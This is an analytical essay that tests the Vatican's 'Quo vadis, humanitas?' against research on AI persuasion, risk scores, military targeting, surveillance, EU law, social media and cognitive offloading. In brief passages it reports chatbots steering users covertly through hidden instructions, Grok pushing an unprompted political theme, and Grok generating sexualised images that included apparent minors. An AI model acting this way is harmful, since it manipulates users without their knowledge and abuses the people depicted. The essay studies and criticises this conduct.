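Many specialists are worried too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. These figures cover harm in general, not the specific risk of people losing control of AI. Some AI researchers also share the commission's concern about a race without caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic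 risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

### Intelligence in a body

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" focuses less on when AGI will arrive than on what it would lack. It describes the dreams of transhumanism as resting on a kind of knowledge "without a body, without limits, without ties, and without moral sense" (n. 41). It presents its own view in only a few lines, and the 2025 Vatican note contains the fuller argument (nn. 10-35).

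That argument begins with an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". In AI research, a machine counts as intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it produces them, as in the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 (n. 11). In the Catholic tradition, intelligence belongs to the whole person. Thomas Aquinas distinguished *ratio*, which reasons step by step, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, which comes before reasoning and supports it (n. 14).

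People do both as creatures with bodies. Body and soul form a single nature, and the soul doesn't normally know anything without the body (nn. 16-17). Much of what a person understands comes from experiences such as an illness, an embrace of reconciliation or a sunset (n. 33). People also learn with and through one another (n. 18). Their intelligence includes a desire to know why things are as they are (n. 21) and a conscience, which makes them responsible for what they decide (n. 39).

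An AI system has no such history. It learns from data that includes recorded human experiences, but it has had none of them itself (n. 31). The Vatican therefore concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence and shouldn't be seen as an artificial form of it (n. 35). It has a moral reason for insisting on the difference. If people come to think of intelligence as the ability to perform tasks, they may start to value one another by that ability, and an unconscious patient or a frail old person would then count for less (n. 34).

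The commission also points to education, in which older generations pass on knowledge that helps the young decide who they are and what their lives are for. It calls a form of knowledge that dispenses with this "a threat to the true good of humanity" (n. 41). Scandroglio (2026), in *L’intelligenza artificiale, una conoscenza amputata e di parte*, an article for an Italian Catholic daily, reads the paragraph to mean that knowledge entrusted only to AI would be both incomplete and false. "Incomplete" is fair, since AI systems have no experience of bringing up children. But the commission doesn't call such knowledge false, and it would be wrong to, because a correct proof is still correct when a machine without a body finds it.

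Catholic teaching itself limits how far the document can appeal to the body. The Church holds that God and angels are intelligent without having bodies, so a body can be a requirement only for human intelligence. On this view, AI lacks the spirit that angels have. The argument therefore depends more on the soul than the emphasis on sunsets and embraces suggests, and giving an AI system a robot's body would not change the theologians' conclusion.

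### Does better performance count against the argument?

Some claims in the 2025 Vatican note can be tested against evidence, and the evidence counts against parts of it. The note states that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (n. 32), which allows that this might change. It also describes human thought as "a creative process that eludes programming" (note 12). Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof invents a completely new construction. If finding a new idea that specialists had missed is creative, then creativity no longer reliably distinguishes people from machines. The Vatican can answer that creativity in its sense requires a "personal subjectivity" (note 40), someone who has a point of view, but then the claim is no longer about what machines can produce.

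The same difficulty affects a popular version of the argument. Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* presents the Christian view that wisdom and moral reasoning are qualities of the soul and "not the output of probabilistic computation". Chatbots produce moral reasoning every day, some of it good. A defender of this view has to say that this output isn't really moral reasoning, however sound it looks.

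Functionalist philosophers object to this. They hold that something is a thought or a belief because of what it does, such as responding to evidence and guiding action, regardless of what it is made of. We can't see another person's understanding directly, so we credit a student with understanding a theorem when she can explain it, apply it to a new case and find the mistake in a bad proof. Functionalists argue that if a machine can do all this as well as she can, a critic who still denies that it understands must be relying on something that has no effect on what it does. Turing argued similarly in 1950 that if only inner experience counts, no one can be sure that anyone else thinks. On the functionalist view, the body matters because it supplies information and gives a creature something to lose, and anything else that did both could replace it.

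The Vatican's own wording strengthens the objection. According to note 10, even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". A functionalist will ask what evidence could change the theologians' minds, and it seems that none could.

The theologians can reply that they were never making a prediction. They can also object that concluding from a performance test that intelligence is only performance assumes what the functionalist set out to prove. The American philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Similarly, the note accepts that AI can simulate empathy but denies that it can feel any (n. 61). Functionalists can answer that simulating some things also produces the real thing, since a computer that simulates addition does add. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more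 like a rainstorm or addition in this respect, and better performance by machines doesn't settle that question.

Kevin Gallagher, writing for the American Catholic magazine Commonweal (2026), thinks the commission is right to stay out of the technical debate. As Gallagher reads the document, the idea that machines could make humanity obsolete is an intellectual error, and the danger is that people will believe it. That position is consistent, and none of the proofs of 2026 refutes it. But if nothing a machine does could count against the theologians' account of intelligence, then the account can't be used to predict what machines will be unable to do. It gives no reason to think that AGI is far off, or that a translator's job is safe if the employer wants only the translation.

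## Does AI increase social control and manipulation?

Most of what the International Theological Commission fears from AI could happen without AGI. It warns about systems already in use in one sentence, "Social control and the risk of manipulation increase" (n. 39), and spreads its reasons over ten paragraphs (nn. 36-45).

Taken together, several passages in "Quo vadis, humanitas?" describe a sequence that starts with secrecy. Some companies run algorithms that they have never shown to any public authority (n. 36). What people do online becomes "material to be analysed and shaped" for power or profit (n. 39). Institutions then let these systems decide who gets medical care or a mortgage, how long a prisoner stays in prison, and whom an army attacks (n. 40). People are poorly placed to object because on social media they compete for recognition and split into hostile camps (nn. 43 and 45).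 The theologians think this leaves political leaders free to make important decisions "based solely on their own will" (n. 43).

The theologians assert this sequence but give little evidence for it. Their notes to these paragraphs mostly cite popes and Vatican documents, along with a book on AI by a Vatican research group and the psychologist Erik Erikson's work on adolescent identity. They cite no experiment or court case. They are careful about automated decisions, writing only of "serious doubts". But the claim that AI increases social control and manipulation is a claim about change, and researchers have tested several steps in the sequence.

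### Can chatbots change political opinions?

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as an example of how a company could steer its users. Users noticed at once, but a company could steer them quietly by having its chatbot favour some sources and arguments over others.

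Chatbots can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with AI models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by about 16 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

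The theologians' account implies that AI gets its power over people from their personal data. The experiments offer little support for this. When Hackenburg and colleagues let the models use information about each participant, opinion moved by less than half a point more on average. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger effect. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job and politics, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more with its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people.

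The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with these details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The advantage remains in the data but falls just short of statistical significance (P = 0.07). *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data may still help a campaign decide whom to approach.

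The models in the British experiments persuaded best when the researchers told them to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the same instruction made their claims less accurate. With it, 62 per cent of GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. Lying itself didn't help, since a model told to invent information persuaded no better than one that wasn't.

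In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The AI beat the debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. The AI probably did better because it could write more. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

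This is where persuasion comes closest to manipulation. Giving people reasons isn't manipulation, and a chatbot that changes a voter's mind with accurate facts may have helped the voter. But the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner was giving them false ones. Someone who changes their mind under those conditions has not really weighed the evidence, even if they were given what looked like arguments.

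Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a short conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly mobilised sympathisers, as campaigners do.

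These effects fade. A median of ten months after the debate experiment, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it regularly. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

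The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, too little to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the hidden group never came across the argument, because they rarely talked about anything related to it. Even those who did changed their views only slightly. People in the hidden group also seem to have sensed something, since they rated their chatbot as more biased and were less keen to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that chatbots are also less persuasive when they seem partisan.

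The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, didn't train it to persuade, and kept it discreet. But they also picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and added features to the platform to bring the subject up more often. A chatbot would have fewer chances to influence political opinions in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

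The risk of manipulation has therefore increased for people whom a campaign, a fraudster or a government can draw into a long conversation. There is much less evidence that chatbots are changing the political views of everyone who uses them for everyday tasks. The theologians' worry about who holds the power has some support. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the chatbots agreed to argue the assigned political case in every conversation. If chatbots always comply, the advantage goes to whoever can pay to deploy them, though it would shift to AI companies if they began choosing which causes their chatbots refuse.

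Disclosing algorithms, as the commission seems to want, would be of limited help because a chatbot consists of billions of numbers that officials couldn't interpret by reading them. But a chatbot can persuade only through what it writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers start to favor one side.

### A disputed risk score

The theologians worry about automated decisions, including the use of AI to assess "the likelihood of reoffending" (n. 40). The best-known dispute over this use is about COMPAS, a commercial program that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. It is an older statistical tool, much simpler than a chatbot, but its maker has kept the formula secret. In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what happened to them over the next two years.

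| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those scored medium or high risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not arrested again, share scored medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica concluded from the last row that the program was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be scored as a risk. The company, then called Northpointe, pointed to the row above, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. It argued that a judge who relied on the score was therefore not treating anyone unfairly.

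Both were right about the numbers, and their conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 60 per cent of those who will be arrested again, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are arrested again. If 500 people in the first group will be arrested again, the score correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, a false alarm rate of 40 per cent. If 400 people in the second group will be arrested again, it correctly flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, a rate of 27 per cent. The score is equally accurate in both groups by the two 60 per cent measures, but it is more likely to wrongly flag people in the first group who will not be arrested again.

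The false alarm rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c, where p is the share of the group arrested again, v is the share of flagged people arrested again, and c is the share of future arrests that the score catches. If v and c are the same for two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the score is perfect. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation from the COMPAS dispute, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time.

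The commission asks which "biases or power systems" influence such programs. In this case, the errors fell unequally, which could have happened without any programmer being prejudiced. But a private company decided, on behalf of a public court, which kind of equality mattered. The data also record arrests rather than crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will look more dangerous than they are.

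The same arithmetic applies to judges' predictions, so none of this shows that judges would do better alone. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, no better than a formula using only age and previous convictions, or than people with no legal training recruited online. In a simulation with New York bail data, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42 per cent without any rise in crime. But in Virginia, where courts used risk scores in practice, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores changed individual sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending, partly because judges often overrode the scores to be lenient to the young.

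In medicine, outside scrutiny has done some good. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program American hospitals used to select patients for extra care judged how ill patients were by predicting how much they would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program ranked them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from about 18 per cent to 47 per cent. The researchers could find the fault only because they had access to the program's predictions, which is a good argument for the openness the theologians ask for.

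### AI and military targeting

The gravest decision on the commission's list is whether to launch a military attack, and it is the one the public knows least about. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran. One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

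The speed of the strikes is therefore much better established than AI's part in the deaths at the school. The system reportedly used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though each officer may have had much longer per target because many can work at once. Outsiders cannot judge whether the human decision was more than a formality without knowing how long officers had and how often they rejected the system's proposals.

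### State surveillance and the European bans

Governments already use AI to identify people who oppose them. In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the Moscow metro, and the police stopped him there a few days later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights, and accepted that the police had used facial recognition to find him. Before such systems existed, police needed an informer or a long search to find one peaceful protester among millions of passengers. In this respect, the commission is right that social control is increasing.

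Governments differ in how far they use this power. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. More than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise them. Researchers who have studied China's "social credit" system find a patchwork of local schemes and blacklists, many of them aimed at companies and people who ignore court debts, rather than the single score for every citizen that Western accounts often describe. Control in Xinjiang has been far harsher. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app there in 2019 and found that it flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity.

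The European Union has banned some of these practices. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) lists the eight bans in the original Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The bans took effect in February 2025, but those closest to the commission's concerns leave considerable gaps.

| Practice | What Article 5 bans | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Persuasion without such techniques or such harm |
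| Social scoring | Scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life | Ordinary credit scores |
| Predicting crime | Predictions based only on profiling or personality | Tools that help officials assess facts about a crime |
| Facial recognition by police | Live identification in public places | Searches for victims, serious suspects or imminent threats, and later searches of recorded footage |

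The other original bans cover exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, indiscriminately collecting face images to build databases, reading emotions at work and in schools, and using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or political opinion.

The ban on manipulation would be hard to apply to politics and is better suited to fraud, even though it seems to answer the theologians directly. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a regulator would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to decide, that they made a choice they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm followed or was likely. A chatbot that moves opinion on basic income by a thirtieth of a standard deviation would probably be allowed.

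Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that since 2 December 2026 providers of older generative AI systems must also mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. This may help platforms trace AI-made propaganda, but it probably won't stop it from persuading readers. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

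For credit, courts and medical care, the Act relies mainly on rules for "high-risk" systems, such as checks on data and human oversight. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of these rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members gave final approval in June to changes that postpone parts of the law, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The Act doesn't apply to military systems, so it doesn't cover the gravest decision in n. 40.

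### Do social media make people hostile?

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" gives social media more credit than its conclusions suggest. It credits social media with more active citizenship and more direct political information (n. 42), and with experiments in direct democracy in which every citizen can make an opinion known (n. 45). It also says social media can protect vulnerable people and expose human rights abuses (n. 44). Anyone with a phone can film a beating, and governments that shut down the internet during protests evidently see this as a threat. Glukhin's supporters publicised his case on the same network that Moscow's police had used to recognise him.

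The commission says social media can cause "strong polarisation" and a "tribalisation" of society into groups held together by likes (n. 45). The algorithms that choose what users see are AI in the narrow sense, and researchers can test their effect on polarisation by changing them. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, working with Facebook's owner Meta, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 American users around the 2020 election. After three months, users' dislike of the other party had not measurably changed. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order and also found no effect on polarisation.

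Results from X are less reassuring. In a 2023 experiment published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues moved users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed. Within seven weeks, those users became more conservative on several issues, though not more hostile to the other side. Moving people back did not reverse the shift. This is some of the best evidence that a platform can influence opinion without anyone arguing for a view. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered X feeds during the 2024 campaign so that users saw less content expressing contempt for opponents or for democracy. After ten days, users felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Showing users more of this content had the opposite effect.

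What people see can make them somewhat more or less hostile, but a feed full of people who agree with them, which is often blamed, seems to matter little over a few months. None of these experiments could measure how fifteen years of social media have changed the behaviour of newspapers, parties and politicians, which affects even people with no account. But comparisons between countries make it unlikely that internet use alone explains hostility between parties. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that this hostility rose sharply in the United States over four decades but fell in Germany, Sweden and Britain, where people also use the internet heavily.

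### Harm to the young

The commission's discussion of children mostly quotes Pope Francis, who in 2019 described the digital world as a place of meeting and information, but also of "loneliness, manipulation, exploitation and violence" (n. 44). His examples include cyberbullying, pornography and gambling. Because the passage is from 2019, it does not discuss companion chatbots.

Studies of average well-being have generally found small effects. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Surveys like these can't separate cause from effect, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Experiments can, but most involve adults. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election.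 Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women under 25, which is consistent with the worry about girls but doesn't confirm it. Australia has barred children under 16 from the main platforms since December 2025, which should in time provide better evidence about teenagers.

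An average is a poor measure of the harms on Francis's list, because a child blackmailed with sexual images suffers terribly even if most of her classmates are fine. AI has made this kind of abuse much easier. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

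The EU's newest ban deals with this directly. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act prohibits AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented and child abuse material made with AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky says companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines should make large providers block such requests. They will do less to stop a teenager who runs a free model at home to make pictures of a classmate, and the police will have to pursue the teenager under ordinary criminal law.

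## Does handing thinking to chatbots weaken the mind?

In n. 46, the International Theological Commission considers how using AI may harm the user. It says the "information revolution" is changing how people know things, because they now look for correlations and calculate success rates where they once developed theories. It adds that delegating "calculation, reasoning and translation" could "diminish the mental agility and creativity of the individual". Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. The commission sees a greater danger in schools and universities, where it fears that people will come to count only what AI can process as knowledge, and will dismiss ethical, philosophical and theological questions as irrelevant or as matters of taste.

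The theologians write only that delegation "could" diminish mental agility. Their evidence is in note 57, which refers to "various recent studies by MIT" but names only one, an experiment on students who wrote essays with and without ChatGPT. The commission attached the note to the sentence about the greater danger, although the experiment has more to do with the sentence before it. The phrase "cognitive debt" appears in the document only in that study's title.

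### The MIT essay study

The debt metaphor comes from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts that Cunningham used it in 1992 to describe the consequences of shipping immature code. The team saves time at first, but the defects may later bring its work almost to a standstill. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) applied the metaphor to thinking. Someone who lets an AI system do the thinking saves effort now but may end up with a weaker memory or less skill.

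The team recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston and analysed the results of 54, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. In each of three sessions, the students had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question from an American university entrance exam, such as "should we always think before we speak?" Eighteen could use only ChatGPT, 18 could search Google without its AI-written answers, and 18 had no tools. During the four-month study, 18 students returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Each wrote on a topic they had already covered.

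The students wore electrode caps for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the voltage changes that brain activity produces at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to calculate "connectivity", a statistical measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are linked. Kosmyna told WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, that it indicates which areas of the brain are communicating and how much. Connectivity doesn't measure intelligence or learning. Kosmyna told Scientific American that a high level can mean someone is deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or are overwhelmed.

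Brain connectivity was highest in the students who wrote alone, lower in the Google group and lowest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also felt least strongly that the essays were their own. The groups differed most in memory. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups.

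The fourth session matters most for the idea of debt, meaning harm that lasts after people stop using the tool. When the former ChatGPT users wrote alone, their connectivity rose but stayed below that of the students who had written alone from the start. A simpler explanation than debt is that they were writing without help for the first time in the study, while the students in the comparison had already done it three times. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, also told Scientific American that rewriting an old essay may use different mental resources from starting a new one. The students who switched to ChatGPT showed higher connectivity than before, the opposite of what Green would have expected.

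Kosmyna and her colleagues were open about most of these limits. The website of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* calls the study preliminary and notes that the participants were few and came from universities close together. They used only one chatbot for one kind of task. The researchers wrote that future studies should examine the long-term effects on memory and creativity. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked writers to avoid phrases such as "brain damage" and "terrifying findings". Asked whether chatbots are making us "dumber", they answered "No!" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the paper's abstract is less careful, stating that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

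### What the critics found

The most detailed published criticism comes from Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the same calculation, it would need about 100 participants to meet the more usual standard of 80 per cent, and with 54 it would have roughly an even chance of detecting the effect. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate its size.

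Their objections to the brain data are more serious. The team compared the groups on many electrode pairs, using up to 1,000 statistical tests, and didn't explain clearly how it chose them or corrected for chance findings. It counted a connection as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections didn't necessarily have less brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the students who wrote alone.

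Stanković and colleagues also found contradictions in the text. In the results of the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users quote their essays more accurately than the students who had switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion it's the other way round. The students who searched Google could quote their essays as well as those who used no tools. If every kind of delegation built up a debt, the Google group should have shown some of it.

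Even in a sample this size, chance would almost never produce a gap in quoting as wide as 15 out of 18 against two. But the result is less surprising than it sounds. Nebel points out in *The Neuroscience Trap* that the researchers told these students to use ChatGPT, that many probably copied its text, and that "it's harder to quote someone else than it is to quote yourself". The interviewers also asked the students about their essays' arguments, which would have been a better test of what they had learned, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper doesn't report the answers.

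The MIT team doesn't seem to have published a reply, and no other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiment by late 2026. The closest study is *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (Khurana and Liew, 2026), which tested 48 pupils at the Texas high school where the researchers are based. The pupils solved problems with ChatGPT as a tutor that gave only hints, as a collaborator, or as a solver that gave the answer. They behaved differently in each case, but their EEG readings didn't differ significantly. The headband recorded from only two points on the forehead and the pupils had two minutes per question, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

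The study the commission cites is therefore good evidence that students remember little of the wording of an essay a chatbot wrote for them, but not that their minds had weakened by the end of the four months. NEPC's *Code Acts in Education*, a commentary on the controversy, links the paper's fame to a wider fascination with locating learning in the brain. Testing what pupils have learned can show whether they are learning less.

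### Experiments in classrooms

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, published in the American journal PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a tutoring version. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with correct solutions, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than the answer.

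| Compared with pupils who had only books and notes | Score in practice, with AI | Score in the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They did better while they had the chatbot but learned less, without realising it. This is much stronger evidence for the commission's worry than the MIT study, because the sample was large, the tools were assigned at random, and the exam measured mathematics. The chatbot also gave wrong answers about half the time. Newer models avoid most of these errors, but that may not help much, because a pupil can copy a correct answer without learning anything.

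The tutoring version avoided the damage but produced no gain in the exam, despite the excellent practice scores. A Harvard trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had a better result. They taught 194 physics students two topics. Each student learned one topic in a class with group work and an instructor, and the other at home with an AI tutor that went through the material step by step. On a test straight after the lesson, the typical student had gained more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. These were motivated students at a selective university, and a test on the same day can't measure what they remembered a month later.

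In a longer World Bank trial in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) offered secondary school pupils six weeks of after-school English lessons in which they used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. The pupils' test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large effect for an educational programme. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the additional teaching.

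How a tool responds and what the pupil asks of it evidently matter a great deal. The Vatican's 2025 note on AI makes the same distinction in its section on education. It accepts that AI can give pupils individual help and quick feedback, but criticizes many programs for merely providing answers instead of prompting pupils to find them (nn. 80-82). The commission cites that section only beside a passage on fake news.

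Schools can choose a tool that withholds answers, but pupils can open one at home that gives them, and many will prefer it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which users preferred the more automated form of help because it took less effort, even though it was worse for their thinking. There are signs of the same thing in everyday study. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor, software that adjusts its exercises to the learner. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot could answer, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. This is weaker evidence about causes than a trial, because other things also changed in those ten years, including the pandemic, but it covers years of ordinary study, while the trials cover a few lessons.

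### Adults at work

In the best-known study of adults, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about the task, and people who trusted their own ability reported thinking more critically. Many said their effort had shifted from producing work to checking it.

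These are people's own impressions of their effort, and nobody tested whether their work or skills had got worse. It is also unclear whether people check less because they trust the AI, or trust it most on easy tasks that need little checking. People often use tools to save effort. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who had saved one computer file remembered the contents of the next one better, presumably because they no longer had to keep the first in mind. Whether offloading harms someone depends partly on what they do with the attention it frees.

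In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin measured skill directly. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, taken without AI, the half who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group had finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did about as well on the quiz as those who had worked without it, and those who let it write the code did worst. The research came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so commercial interest can hardly explain the result.

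*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, from April 2026, covers more people and simpler tasks. In randomised trials with more than 1,200 participants, some had an AI assistant for about ten minutes while they worked on problems such as arithmetic or reading comprehension. After the researchers took it away, they solved fewer problems and gave up more often than participants who had never had it. The problems probably felt harder and less worth the trouble once people knew how quickly a machine could do them, since ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget arithmetic.

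On creativity, the evidence fits the commission's wording fairly well. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas more creative on average, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with, but these stories also resembled one another more. The MIT team similarly found that essays within each group tended to mention the same things. In experiments with about 1,100 people, Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that AI help improved people's ideas while they had it, but that they then tended to do worse alone than people who had practised without it.

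### Doing worse without the tool, or losing an ability

Most of these results show that people did worse without AI after using it. They may have lost an ability, or they may never have acquired it. The Turkish pupils were learning the material for the first time, so they hadn't forgotten how to solve the exam problems. The engineers didn't know the library before the experiment either. People can also have an ability and fail to use it for a while, as probably happened in the ten-minute trials.

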